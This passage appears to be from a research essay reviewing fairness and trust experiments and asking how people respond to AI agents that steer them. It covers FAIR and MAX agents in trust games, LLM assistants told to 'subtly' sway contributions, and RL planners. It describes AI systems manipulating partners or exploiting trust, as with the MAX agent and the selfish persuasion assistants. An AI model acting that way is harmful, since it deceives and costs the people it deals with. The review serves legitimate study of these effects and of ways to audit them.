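This matters for trained machines because they resemble both the computer and the third party. The FAIR agent has no use for the money, and its designers chose its goal. People might not mind a low repayment if they see it as the output of a device, but they might resent it as much as a low offer from a greedy partner if they see it as the designers' decision.

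Blount's experiment has weaknesses, though. As Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) point out in *Testing theories of fairness*, participants who faced human proposers had to decide as both proposer and responder before they learned which role counted. This made them imagine themselves in the proposer's place, while participants who faced the random device didn't have to. In one condition, the experimenters also made the offers themselves while participants believed the offers came from real proposers, and some may have noticed. In Theo Offerman's later experiment, which avoided these problems, people were 67% more likely to reduce an opponent's payoff when the opponent had deliberately treated them badly than when a computer had made the same choice.

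### Dice that imitate people

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment used a game that allows both kindness and harm. Players A and B start with 12 points each. A can give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6 points from B. B can then send points back to A or spend points to punish A, who loses three points for each point B spends. B must choose a response to each of A's 13 possible moves before learning which one A made.

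The researchers recruited 112 students in Zurich. In 33 pairs, A chose the move. In the other 23, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to determine it. The dice gave each move the same probability as among human players in an earlier experiment. Every B knew these probabilities, so B could not object that the dice were more likely than a person to produce a hostile move. In both versions, A was a real person who kept the points, so the same amount of money was at stake.

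When A chose to take 6 points, B responded by reducing A's total by another 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.4 when dice determined the same loss. When A chose to give 6 points, B sent back an average of 6.6, compared with 1.4 when dice determined the same gain. The median response to a dice roll was to do nothing, whatever the result.

An aversion to unequal outcomes can't explain the difference. After A gives 6 points, A has 6 left and B has 30, so B would have to return 12 to make them equal. After a lucky roll, Bs returned so little on average that they finished about 21 points ahead, and most seemed comfortable with that.

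Falk and colleagues separated the two influences by estimating how strongly B's response changed with A's move. When dice determined the move, each additional point that A gave (or refrained from taking) improved B's response by about 0.3 points, an effect that was only weakly significant. When a person chose the move, the improvement was about 1.2 points. On this estimate, the outcome accounts for roughly a quarter of the response and the intention for the rest.

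Individual behaviour followed the same pattern. Among B players facing the dice, 30% acted selfishly, never rewarding or punishing anything, compared with none of those facing a person. This fits Nunnari and Pozzi's finding that estimates of people's dislike of being behind are higher in games with a responsive opponent.

The groups were small, and asking B to respond to rolls that hadn't happened yet may have exaggerated the difference. People might get angry at dice only once a bad roll affects them.

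### Options not taken

People can also infer an intention from what someone could have done instead. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher had proposers choose between two offers in a small ultimatum game. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other varied. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the offer of 2, but only 9% did when the proposer's alternative was to keep all 10.

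The original Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts the same rejection rate in both cases. Anyone with α above one third rejects an offer of 2 out of 10, and anyone below that accepts it, regardless of what else the proposer could have offered. Models in which kindness depends on beliefs and alternatives explain the results better, but they don't explain every rejection, because some responders rejected the offer even when the proposer had no alternative.

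Responders also consider what the proposer knew. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser in which players divided 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal splits much more often if they knew that the proposer was aware of the chips' values. A proposer who didn't know the values had an excuse. The designers of the FAIR agent would find it hard to plead ignorance if investors complained about equal totals, because they wrote that goal into the reward.

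In the usual ultimatum game, rejecting a low offer both hurts the proposer and closes the gap, so it is hard to tell which of these the responder wants. In another experiment by Falk and his co-authors, a rejection took only 2 units from each player, so rejecting an 8–2 offer left 6 and 0, which is the same gap. The rejection rate was 19%, compared with 56% when a rejection wiped out both payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that about a third of ordinary rejections could come from a pure wish to punish. The true share could be higher, because punishment was also less effective in the modified game, where giving up 2 units took only 2 from the proposer instead of the usual 8.

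### Rewarding trust

Most of these experiments study how people punish bad treatment, whereas the FAIR agent relied mostly on people responding well to good treatment. The best evidence for that response comes from one-round trust games, where nobody can be generous in order to profit later.

*Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games* (McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, 2003) compared two versions of a trust game. In one, the first mover could choose whether to trust the second, and 17 of 27 did. In the other, the rules forced the first mover to trust. About two thirds of second movers cooperated when their partner had chosen to trust them, compared with about one third when their partner had no choice.

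Cox and Deck (2006), in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, found almost the same thing. In their game, the first mover can end the game with $10 for each player or pass the decision on. The second mover can then take $25 and leave $15 for the first mover, or take all $40. When the first mover had chosen to pass the decision on, 21 of 33 second movers shared the money. When a coin toss had made that choice, 7 of 20 did, and when the experimenters had put the second mover in charge of the money, 8 of 24 did.

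The table compares these results with those from the dice experiment.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Partner chose | Chance or the rules decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | Points the partner lost after taking 6 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Falk and colleagues | Points the partner got back after giving 6 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| McCabe and colleagues | Second movers who cooperated | about two thirds | about one third |
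| Cox and Deck | Second movers who cooperated | 64% | 34% |

When there was no intention for people to respond to, about half of the cooperation in the trust games remained, but only about a fifth of the rewards and punishments in the dice experiment did.

Other studies found that intentions mattered less for rewards. In an experiment by Gary Charness, workers put in more effort for higher wages even when a random device had set the wage. In another, by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, people rewarded a partner who had chosen to be kind no more than one who had no choice. Fehr and Schmidt therefore concluded in 2006 that intentions clearly matter when people punish, but that the wish for equality or for a larger total probably matters more when they reward. Falk and colleagues reply that in some of these studies a reward also greatly increased the joint total, which may have hidden the effect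 of intentions. They add that in some, the first mover could be more or less kind but never hostile. Their own game avoided both problems. The evidence on rewards still looks less settled than that on punishment.

Cox and Deck also tested what happens when the intention is uncertain. They told second movers that there was a 25% chance that the computer had reversed the first mover's choice, so a partner who appeared to trust them might have tried to end the game. Eleven of 20 second movers still shared, a rate not significantly lower than in the ordinary game. Cox and Deck interpret this as people giving their partners the benefit of the doubt. If people do the same for machines, they might feel some of the gratitude for the FAIR agent's early repayments that they would feel for a gift. But the sample was only 20 people, who knew that their partner was human.

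### What should change with a machine partner?

If people see a machine as having no intentions, like a pair of dice, they should react to what they earn and care little about why the machine acted as it did. Steering then wouldn't bother them as long as the split was good. If they think the machine's actions reflect its own aims or its designers' aims, it should matter to them that a large repayment was meant to bring in more money.

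The dice experiment suggests that people who could take more may not leave a fair share for a partner without intentions. When Falk and colleagues removed the intention, many people acted in their own interest instead of aiming for an equal split. We should expect even less sharing with machines, because the dice decided a real person's earnings, while a machine can't spend money. Even someone who cares a lot about equality between people could see no reason to leave money for a program.

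This makes selfish behaviour towards machines hard to interpret. People might act selfishly because they don't think a machine can be kind, or because they don't think it can benefit from kindness. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary who gets the machine's earnings as well as who decides.

### Exploiting cooperative machines

People often treat machine partners worse than human ones. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews the evidence and describes a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be artificial. Karpus and colleagues (2021), which the review cites, reported that people were more willing to exploit machines and felt less guilty about it.

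A 2019 experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues isolated the effect of telling people that their partner is a machine. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants were told they were playing with a bot. The bots' programming was the same in both cases, so the change came from what people believed about their partner.

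Yasseri and colleagues conclude that responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to return them are separate parts of cooperation. People may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. This may partly explain why the Chinese students who knew they were playing a computer resisted extortion so little in the long game.

In the trust game with the FAIR agent, however, the human has little opportunity to exploit the machine, because the machine divides the money. An investor who feels no obligation to a machine can only send less, which also reduces what they can earn, so mistrust is a more relevant risk than exploitation.

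### Trusting an algorithm

*The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023) measured both with 101 participants. Each played a repeated trust game against the same algorithm, alternating between the two roles. The first mover decided whether to trust the second. If trusted, the second mover could honour that trust, which gave each player 20 points, or take 40 and leave the first with nothing. The algorithm was set to honour trust 75% of the time in one block of rounds and 25% in the other.

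The researchers told one group that their opponent was the experimenter, whom they had met on a video call. This group trusted the opponent 43% of the time. A second group, which had no video call and knew it was playing an algorithm, trusted it 23% of the time. The algorithm's actual behaviour affected trust about as much as how it was described. Participants trusted it 42% of the time in the block where it honoured trust three quarters of the time, and 22% of the time in the block where it did so one quarter of the time.

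The effect of the algorithm's reliability didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who knew they faced a machine still adjusted to how reliable it was, but they trusted it less at the start and lost trust faster as the game went on.

When participants had to decide whether to honour their opponent's trust, they did so 34% of the time with the supposed person and 20% with the algorithm. The overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so the lower rate doesn't establish that people exploited the algorithm.

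A third group met the experimenter on a video call but knew that their opponent was an algorithm. They trusted it 30% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other groups. Some of the apparent mistrust of machines may have come from playing alone. The points were also worth nothing, so participants had less reason than the FAIR agent's partners to care about their scores.

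### The same language model under three descriptions

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play three prisoner's dilemma games of 50 rounds each. The researchers described the opponent as a person in one game, a rule-based program in another and a large language model in the third, but it was always GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, instructed to maximise its own score. The description significantly affected most measures of cooperation, and participants' comments suggested that this was because they interpreted each opponent differently.

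The two machine descriptions also gave people different ideas of who was responsible for the moves. Participants learned that expert programmers had carefully designed the rule-based program's algorithms, but that nobody had trained or manipulated the language model for the experiment. So people could have blamed the programmers for the rule-based program's hostile moves and the language model itself for its own. But the researchers also described the rule-based program as more predictable, so a difference between the two games wouldn't show whether people were thinking about designers.

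Another difficulty is that the model could respond to what each participant did. If someone was slightly more suspicious of one opponent and defected early, the model might have defected in return, which would have seemed to justify the suspicion. Unlike the dice experiment, this one didn't hold the opponent's moves fixed, so part of the apparent effect of the description may be due to differences in those moves.

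### When nobody can see what the machine did

Other results suggest that the label may not matter at all in some settings. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used a public-goods game with groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token in the pot returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who contributed it, so each player earned more by keeping tokens, but the group earned more if everyone contributed.

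The researchers told some groups that the bot was a person and others that it was an AI. The bot followed one of three strategies unknown to participants: it put in everything, put in nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The final sample had 236 people.

The label made almost no difference to how much people contributed. The estimated difference was less than half a token, and a statistical test that the researchers hadn't planned in advance ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction. People contributed more when the rest of their group had contributed more in the previous round, whether or not they thought the group included an AI. The label also didn't affect how they behaved in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

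Neither the bot's label nor its strategy made a significant difference to contributions. The strategy did make a large difference to earnings, so the label result doesn't show that people judge machines by results alone. If the others contributed the same amounts, each person received 37.5 more tokens per round with a bot that put in everything than with one that put in nothing. But participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell which player had been generous and which had been free-riding. They therefore couldn't infer the bot's intentions, and Mutzner and colleagues think this is why the label didn't matter.

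In the trust game with the FAIR agent, by contrast, the investor sees every repayment and knows that the only other player made it. Because the investor can interpret each repayment, the null result from the public-goods game may not carry over.

### How people rate a machine's fairness

Choices in a game only indirectly show what people think, since someone can resent a partner and still cooperate out of self-interest. Mutzner and colleagues therefore also asked participants for their opinions. Ratings of the group's fairness and trustworthiness didn't differ significantly between the two labels. Participants who believed they had an AI in their group rated it as fair and trustworthy, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. Most thought it had contributed to the group's success and said they wouldn't blame it for failure.

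These ratings seem generous, given that about a third of the AI-labelled bots put nothing into the pot. Participants couldn't see this, so their ratings probably reflect how the game went overall and what they already thought of AI, rather than what the bot did. Their unwillingness to blame the bot might mean that they saw no intentions in it, or that they had no evidence against it.

In one study reviewed by Yasseri and colleagues, Kevin McKee and colleagues had people play a social dilemma with agents trained by reinforcement learning, as the FAIR agent was. An agent's perceived warmth and competence helped predict whether people preferred it and wanted to keep playing with it, even after accounting for its performance. So people's opinions of a machine partner depend on more than what it earns for them. But in another study in the review, in which Cui and Yasseri described team managers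 as human or AI, people's evaluations of their manager depended on whether they had received an award. AI managers that the researchers had presented as female got particularly negative evaluations from people who had missed out.

Neither study asked people what they thought the machine was trying to do. Investors might have found the FAIR agent warm in the early rounds because it was generous, without realising why it repaid so much. Yasseri and colleagues note that fluent language can make a system appear to have intentions, so results from programs that only make repayments may understate how readily people attribute motives to a chatbot.

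### Steering with the split held fixed

None of these experiments with machines varies whether the machine steers its partner while keeping the split the same. Liefooghe and colleagues' algorithm honoured trust at a preset rate and did not try to influence anyone. Mutzner and colleagues' bots followed simple rules, and nobody could observe their individual moves. Jiang and colleagues' language model may have tried to influence its opponents, but it had the same instructions in every condition. The experiments mostly test whether people react to a machine because it is a machine, which is a separate question from whether they would react to what the FAIR agent was trying to do.

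A closer test could borrow its method from the dice experiment. Researchers could train a FAIR agent, build a second trustee that follows a fixed repayment rule, and find games in which both made the same repayments and finished with the same earnings. New participants could see the record of one of these games, along with a true description of the trustee that played it, and rate how fair that trustee had been. Equal ratings would favour the view that people judge a machine by the split. If the FAIR agent got lower ratings, its aims would have counted against it even though the earnings were the same. Researchers could also name the designers in only some of the descriptions, to find out whose aims people had in mind.

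## Does being steered cost the partner anything the split does not show?

A person who earned as much as the FAIR agent might still come away less willing to cooperate, easier for the next machine to exploit, or with less control over their own choices. Payment records would not show these effects, because they cover only the earnings from one game.

Dezfouli and colleagues do not report what their players did after the tenth round. The evidence on whether people become less willing to cooperate comes from other experiments. Most of those used threats and rules, which are less subtle than a well-timed repayment.

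### Threats in a trust game

*Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) reports a one-round trust game between human players. The investor and trustee each started with 10 units, and the investor named the amount they wanted back. In 24 pairs, the investor could only ask. In another 45, investors could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than they asked for, and 30 of them did.

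| | No fine available | Investor chose not to threaten | Investor threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the tripled money returned | 40.6% | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| Investor's earnings | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Trustee's earnings | 21.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 |

Investors who threatened earned less than they would have by keeping their 10 units. They had also sent less, but the threat still lowered repayments by about 4.6 units after Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the amounts sent and requested.

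Threats lowered returns mainly when investors asked for more than an equal split. Both players started with the same amount, so returning two thirds of the tripled money made them equal. When investors asked for more than that, trustees returned 22% under threat and 60.1% without it. When investors asked for that much or less, trustees returned 35.2% and 43%, and the difference wasn't significant. This helps the case for the FAIR agent, since it suggests that pressure towards an equal split loses little goodwill. But with 45 pairs divided four ways, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

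Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *When Punishment Fails*, ran the game with 266 pairs to test whether trustees resented the investor's decision to threaten them with a fine. In some sessions the investor made that decision. In others, an experimenter settled it by drawing envelopes in front of the trustees, who knew that the investors did not know a fine was possible. When investors asked for an equal split or less, it made no detectable difference whether the threat came from the investor or the draw.

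The size of the request did matter. When investors asked for less than $8, trustees returned 43.4% under threat of a $4 fine and 26.0% without it. For larger requests, they returned an average of 22.0% with the threat and 29.5% without it. That difference wasn't significant, but threatened trustees now most often returned nothing. Houser and colleagues suggest that a threat makes people stop considering fairness and calculate what would earn them the most.

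This fits poorly with the dice experiment, in which intentions mattered a great deal. But if Houser and colleagues are right about threats, hiding the steering wouldn't prevent this harm, because people can start calculating without seeing an intention. An investor who sends more because the last repayment was good may also come to treat trust as a calculation. So far this is only a possibility. The FAIR agent never threatened anyone, and its partners' investments rose during the game. Any loss of goodwill would have to appear later, when those investors deal with others who reward trust less promptly.

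### After the pressure stops

Rules can have a similar effect to fines. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, let one player, the principal, set a minimum level of performance before another player, the agent, decided how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated two of the earlier treatments four times, with 476 participants in all. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel out much of its benefit. When they ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they did, the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to object to control more strongly when objecting doesn't reduce their pay. So if researchers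 asked the FAIR agent's partners whether they minded the steering, the answers might overstate how much it would reduce their cooperation.

In both experiments, people were still under pressure when they made their choices. Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, also measured what people did after the pressure was removed. They had 500 students in Switzerland play a game in which an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses an effort from 1 to 20. In some phases, each lasting ten rounds, the employer could add a fine for missing a target or a bonus for reaching it.

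When players changed partners every round, average effort was 6.29 with fines or bonuses and 4.51 without. In the next phase, when nobody could use fines or bonuses, effort fell to 1.84 among players who had experienced them, compared with 4.24 among those who never had. In pairs that stayed together, effort after the incentives ended was 12.55, compared with 16.91 in pairs that had never had them.

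These large differences came more from a change in the employers, who had been using the incentives, than from a change in the workers' goodwill. Employers offered lower wages, while workers responded to any given wage much as before. A designer who worries about lasting effects should therefore look at both the partner and how the steering agent treats it once steering no longer benefits the agent. The MAX agent, which returns nothing in the last round, is an extreme case.

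### Trust that another machine can use

A person can also lose by becoming more willing to cooperate. FAIR and MAX agents both open generously with cautious investors, so an investor can't tell from a large early repayment which one they are playing with. Someone who has played only with FAIR agents will have learned to expect a fair result after a generous opening, and a MAX agent profits from that expectation.

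Compared with never investing, people in the experiment gained on average about 40 units with the FAIR agent and lost about 55 with the MAX agent. If p is the share of FAIR agents among the machines a person might meet, then as a rough estimate, trusting them all is profitable only when 40p > 55(1 − p), or p is above about 58%. A person who has met only FAIR agents would reasonably put p much higher, and might be badly wrong about the next machine.

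Investors may also learn to ignore a warning sign. Both agents start generously and then return a smaller share. With the FAIR agent, the drop does not harm the investor, because the investments have grown, but with the MAX agent it is the first sign of trouble. An investor who has once seen the drop prove harmless may wait a few rounds too long to react the next time.

The natural reply is that the investor was right to trust the FAIR agent, because they expected decent treatment and got it. If a MAX agent later takes their money, its designers are to blame and not the FAIR agent, just as an honest shopkeeper isn't to blame when a swindler copies their friendly manner. If honest dealing counted as a harm whenever someone could imitate it, nobody could deal honestly without causing harm.

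I think this reply is right about blame, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about what people learn. An investor who concludes that the FAIR agent treats them fairly is right. But if they generalize to other machines that open generously, they will be wrong as long as there are MAX agents around, and the opening is much of what the investor has to go on.

Other ways of reaching equal totals would leave people with a safer habit. Suppose an investor sends all 20 units as long as the trustee returns half, and stops for good the first time it returns less. If a dishonest trustee keeps everything in round k, the investor has earned 30 units in each earlier round and keeps 20 in each later one, for a total of

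30(k − 1) + 20(10 − k) = 170 + 10k

The investor ends up with 180 units if the trustee cheats in the first round, 200 if it cheats in the third and 270 if it waits until the last. They can never end up more than 20 units worse off than if they had sent nothing. A person who learned to expect an even split in every round could take this test to any new partner. But sending all 20 units at the start takes some nerve, and the FAIR agent's early generosity was aimed at people who lacked it.

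Nobody seems to have tested whether people who have played with a FAIR agent lose more to a MAX agent afterwards. Gächter and colleagues' results suggest that habits can carry over to new partners, since their players changed partners every round and still behaved differently after the incentives ended. A direct test would be easy to run. One group would first play a FAIR agent, another would play a trustee with a fixed rule, and a third would have no first game. All three groups would then play a MAX agent.

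### Does steering wear off?

How much this matters depends on how long the influence lasts. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) compared AI assistants that argued for cooperation with assistants that argued against it. In the study, 1,283 people played 307 games in groups of up to five. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute to preventing a fictional flood. If the group contributed an average of at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost them.

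Players in the control groups just made a choice. In other groups, players made a provisional choice, chatted with an assistant based on a large language model for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. The assistants were told to influence players "subtly" to give either more or less. Some assistants also adapted their arguments to how much each player cared about other people's earnings, as measured by an earlier test. Players in some other groups saw a fixed message in favour of cooperation instead of chatting.

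| Condition | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group reached the target (out of 5) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

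The cooperative assistants raised contributions by about 0.3 tokens (4–5%), while the selfish assistants lowered them by 0.7 to 0.9 tokens (11–14%). The selfish assistants also made the players poorer, although their arguments were about keeping more money. The personalised version cut the average bonus by 28%.

The cooperative effect was clearest in the first round and then faded, even though the assistant appeared in every round. The selfish effect remained significant throughout the game. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

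They may be right, but the game itself could have produced much of the difference. The selfish assistants typically suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested giving only one more. The control groups already gave slightly more than the target, and tokens above the target are wasted, so a cooperative assistant had a weaker argument for giving more once a group was succeeding. But a small fall was enough to miss the target, and players who had just seen their group fail had a reason to give less the next time, whatever the assistant told them.

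The experiment also can't show how long an effect outlasts the assistant, because the assistant never left. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested this with a simpler kind of influence. Groups of four drew tokens from a shared resource for ten rounds. In the first five, some players saw a number already filled in, which they were free to change. A player who took x tokens when the group took X earned

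x(2.3 − 0.025X)

If everyone accepted a default of 11, each player earned 13.2 units, the best the group could do. If everyone accepted a default of 23, they exhausted the resource and earned nothing. The high default led people to take more, and the low one led them to take less. Both effects were temporary, and the cooperative one again faded faster.

This weakens the argument about transferable trust. If cooperative habits wear off quickly, a person who has played with a FAIR agent won't bring much extra trust to the next machine. Playing with a MAX agent first may do more harm. Someone who has just lost money to one may send very little to the next trustee, and a FAIR agent would then have to be even more generous to gain their trust. The comparison with the assistants and defaults is loose, though, because they offered only words and numbers, while the FAIR agent paid people. In the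 trust game, every extra unit sent also adds to the joint total, so a higher investment can keep producing gains each round.

### Finding steering in the record

An investor can't compare their own game with the one they would have played against a trustee that didn't steer. Someone with the records of many players might be able to. George and colleagues propose a method for the bandit task (the one with the squares) and the go/no-go task (the one with the shapes).

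They fit a small neural network with four memory cells to a person's choices and use it to calculate where the person's leaning would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing a particular square and winning nothing. This point was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under the steering machine. If these are log-odds, as the units elsewhere in their summary suggest, the chance of choosing one of the squares rose from about 44% to 75%. An auditor would calculate the same point for each user of a real system and flag anyone who had drifted outside the normal range.

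The method also predicts, before steering begins, who is likely to give in (correlation −0.60). The 36% of people who resisted began with almost no preference. These predictions could help protect vulnerable users, but a designer could just as easily use them to pick targets.

George and colleagues' tests don't include a trust game, and their method may not transfer easily to one. A person who keeps choosing a square that never gives a reward is making a mistake, so a drift toward that square is suspicious, but an investor who sends more after good repayments may be behaving sensibly. An audit of this kind might flag the partners of both FAIR and MAX agents, and someone would still have to check the repayments to find out which partners had a complaint.

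### Control over one's own choices

Suppose a person decides before the game to risk no more than 5 units a round. The FAIR agent's early repayments tempt them to send 15, and with an equal split they earn 25 units a round instead of the 20 they would have kept by sending nothing. They never lose goodwill towards others or meet a MAX agent. But a program whose purpose they didn't know has still led them to give up a limit they set for themselves.

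Some philosophers would say that the designers wronged this person, even though the person gained. On their view, people run their own lives when they act for reasons they can examine and accept. If someone secretly arranges another person's experiences to produce a particular decision, that decision depends on a plan the other person can't examine, and so can't accept or refuse. In Kant's terms, this treats the person merely as a means. The gain doesn't cancel the wrong, just as a burglar who leaves more than they took has still broken in. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum likewise object to manipulation mainly because it undermines autonomy.

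People who judge actions by how well lives go will ask what the investor has lost. They can agree that autonomy usually matters. John Stuart Mill, who judged actions by their effect on happiness, defended individual liberty partly because people tend to know their own interests best, and partly because they develop their judgement by using it. These are reasons to expect that steering will normally leave people worse off. But they don't apply if this investor is richer, has no regrets and chooses as well as before, and it is then hard to name anyone the steering harmed. The random trustee also changed how much people invested, and nobody thinks that its chance repayments violated their autonomy.

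A defender of autonomy can answer that no one directs chance toward a goal. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A servant with a kind master, for example, still depends on the master staying kind. The FAIR agent's partners were in a somewhat similar position, because the designers had a working model of how investors respond and could use the same method against them by changing the reward, as they did with the MAX agent. But the investors could leave, which the servant can't easily do.

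Someone who cares only about welfare can treat this dependence as a risk, equal to the chance that the designers change the reward times what people would then lose. The two sides still disagree about a machine that is certain to stay fair. In a game for a couple of dollars, I would side with the welfare-based reply, since most players probably came for the money and can keep all 20 of their units in any round.

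The reply is less convincing when the choice involves more than money. A limit on savings or working hours may reflect how someone wants to live, and then breaking it leaves them worse off even if welfare is all that counts. The FAIR agent could not tell such a limit from ordinary nervousness.

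## Does steering still work when it is explained?

If the FAIR agent could raise investments only while investors didn't know its strategy, the view that shaping is fair under certain conditions would lose its strongest example. Designers would have to choose between an honest agent and an effective one. Nobody seems to have rerun the trust game with the agent's strategy explained, but researchers have explained steering to people in related settings and measured their responses.

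The results look contradictory unless we separate three things that a designer can disclose:

- Identity: the partner is a machine.
- Goal: what the designers trained it to achieve, such as equal total earnings.
- Rule: how it responds to what the person does, for example by repaying very small early investments generously so that the person will send more.

Knowing one of these doesn't mean knowing the others. An investor who knows that a program aims for equal totals still can't predict its next repayment.

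### A planner for a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, extended the trust game to four people who share a pool of money. A planner decides how much of the pool to offer each player in each round. The players keep as much as they like and return the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. The game ends after 40 rounds, or earlier if the pool is empty. The players don't know the number of rounds.

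If the planner offers the whole pool and everyone returns five sevenths of their share, the pool refills exactly. Each player then keeps about 14 units per round, or 571 over the game. If everyone instead keeps their whole share in the first round, each gets 50 units and the game ends. But a player who returns less than the others earns more in that round, so everyone is tempted to leave the refilling to someone else.

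Two obvious rules handle this badly. An equal rule offers each player a quarter of the pool, so free riders are offered as much as players who return more. A proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round. Anyone who returns nothing gets nothing, so they have nothing to return in the next round and can never rejoin.

Koster and colleagues trained their planner much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained the FAIR agent. They fitted neural networks to 537 earlier games until the networks played like people, and then trained the planner on these simulated players. The planner's reward was the total amount that the four players kept, whereas the FAIR agent's reward depended on equality and not on the joint total.

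The researchers then tested the planner and the simpler rules with 640 new people, in 40 groups per condition. The table gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount.

| | Equal rule | Proportional rule | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount the players kept | lowest | highest of the simple rules | about 150% more than under the proportional rule |
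| Gini coefficient | about 0.1 | just under 0.4 | just over 0.2 |
| Games that lasted 40 rounds | 5% | 60% | 65% |

The equal rule's low inequality reflects levelling down, since most groups soon emptied the pool and nobody earned much. No game under the proportional rule ended with all four players still taking part, while many of the planner's games did.

The planner typically withheld offers for one to five rounds from players who had returned nothing, then made them a more generous offer. It also divided larger pools more evenly. Koster and colleagues found that its offers were linked more strongly to what players returned in the same round than in earlier or later rounds, and they conclude that generous offers coaxed players into returning more. Part of that link is automatic, because nobody can return more than they receive. But the large offers after an exclusion resemble the FAIR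 agent's large early repayments, because in both cases the machine gives money to someone who hasn't earned it by contributing and gets more back later.

### Turning the planner's behaviour into a rule

The planner's network was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitates it. The rule divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. If the pool contains R units, the part that it divides equally is

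w = (R/200)²²

The high exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what the rule offers a player who returned nothing in the last round.

| Units in the pool | Part divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 200 | 100% | 50 |

A free rider therefore gets almost nothing while the pool is low, and a full share again once the others have refilled it.

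In the next two experiments, Koster and colleagues explained this rule to the people who played under it. They wrote that the planner would tend to give something to everyone when the pool was large, and would favour those who had returned the most when it was small. They were deliberately vague with people who played with the trained planner, telling them only that its goal was for all players to make as much money as possible.

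In the first of these experiments, groups earned about as much under the explained rule as with the planner, and both earned more than groups under the proportional rule. The explained rule also produced less inequality than either alternative. For the second experiment, the researchers retrained the planner on a larger set of games and ran 80 groups per condition. Groups earned somewhat more with the new planner than under the explained rule, but again with more inequality.

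In a questionnaire afterwards, players rated the explained rule as fairer and easier to understand than the planner, and were more willing to play under it again, even in the experiment where groups had earned more under the planner.

This is good evidence that steering needn't be hidden. The explained rule worked on people who had read a description of it, and it steers people in much the same way as the planner, by cutting off free riders and later bringing them back with a full share.

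The ratings are harder to interpret because the rule and the planner behaved differently, and the researchers also explained one more fully than the other. Players may have called the rule fairer because it left them more equal, and they might have done so without any explanation. To find out, researchers would need one group that played under the simple rule without an explanation and another that received a full explanation of the planner. The first group would be easy to add, but the second might be impossible, because a network that bases its offers on a memory of the whole game may have no accurate description short enough for players to use.

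The researchers had also explained the proportional rule to players, but it still did worse than the planner. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, either under that rule or with the retrained planner. The instructions for the proportional rule now added that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. Even so, earnings under that rule fell from the first game to the third, while earnings with the planner rose. People who knew the planner's goal and had time to get used to its methods became more responsive to it.

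Unlike the FAIR agent, however, the planner earned nothing itself, and its stated goal was to make the players richer. An investor who learns that a machine is trying to earn as much as they do has less reason to be pleased.

### Training a planner to win votes

In Koster and colleagues' common-pool game, the designers chose the goal and then told people about it. An earlier study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), instead made the players' approval the goal.

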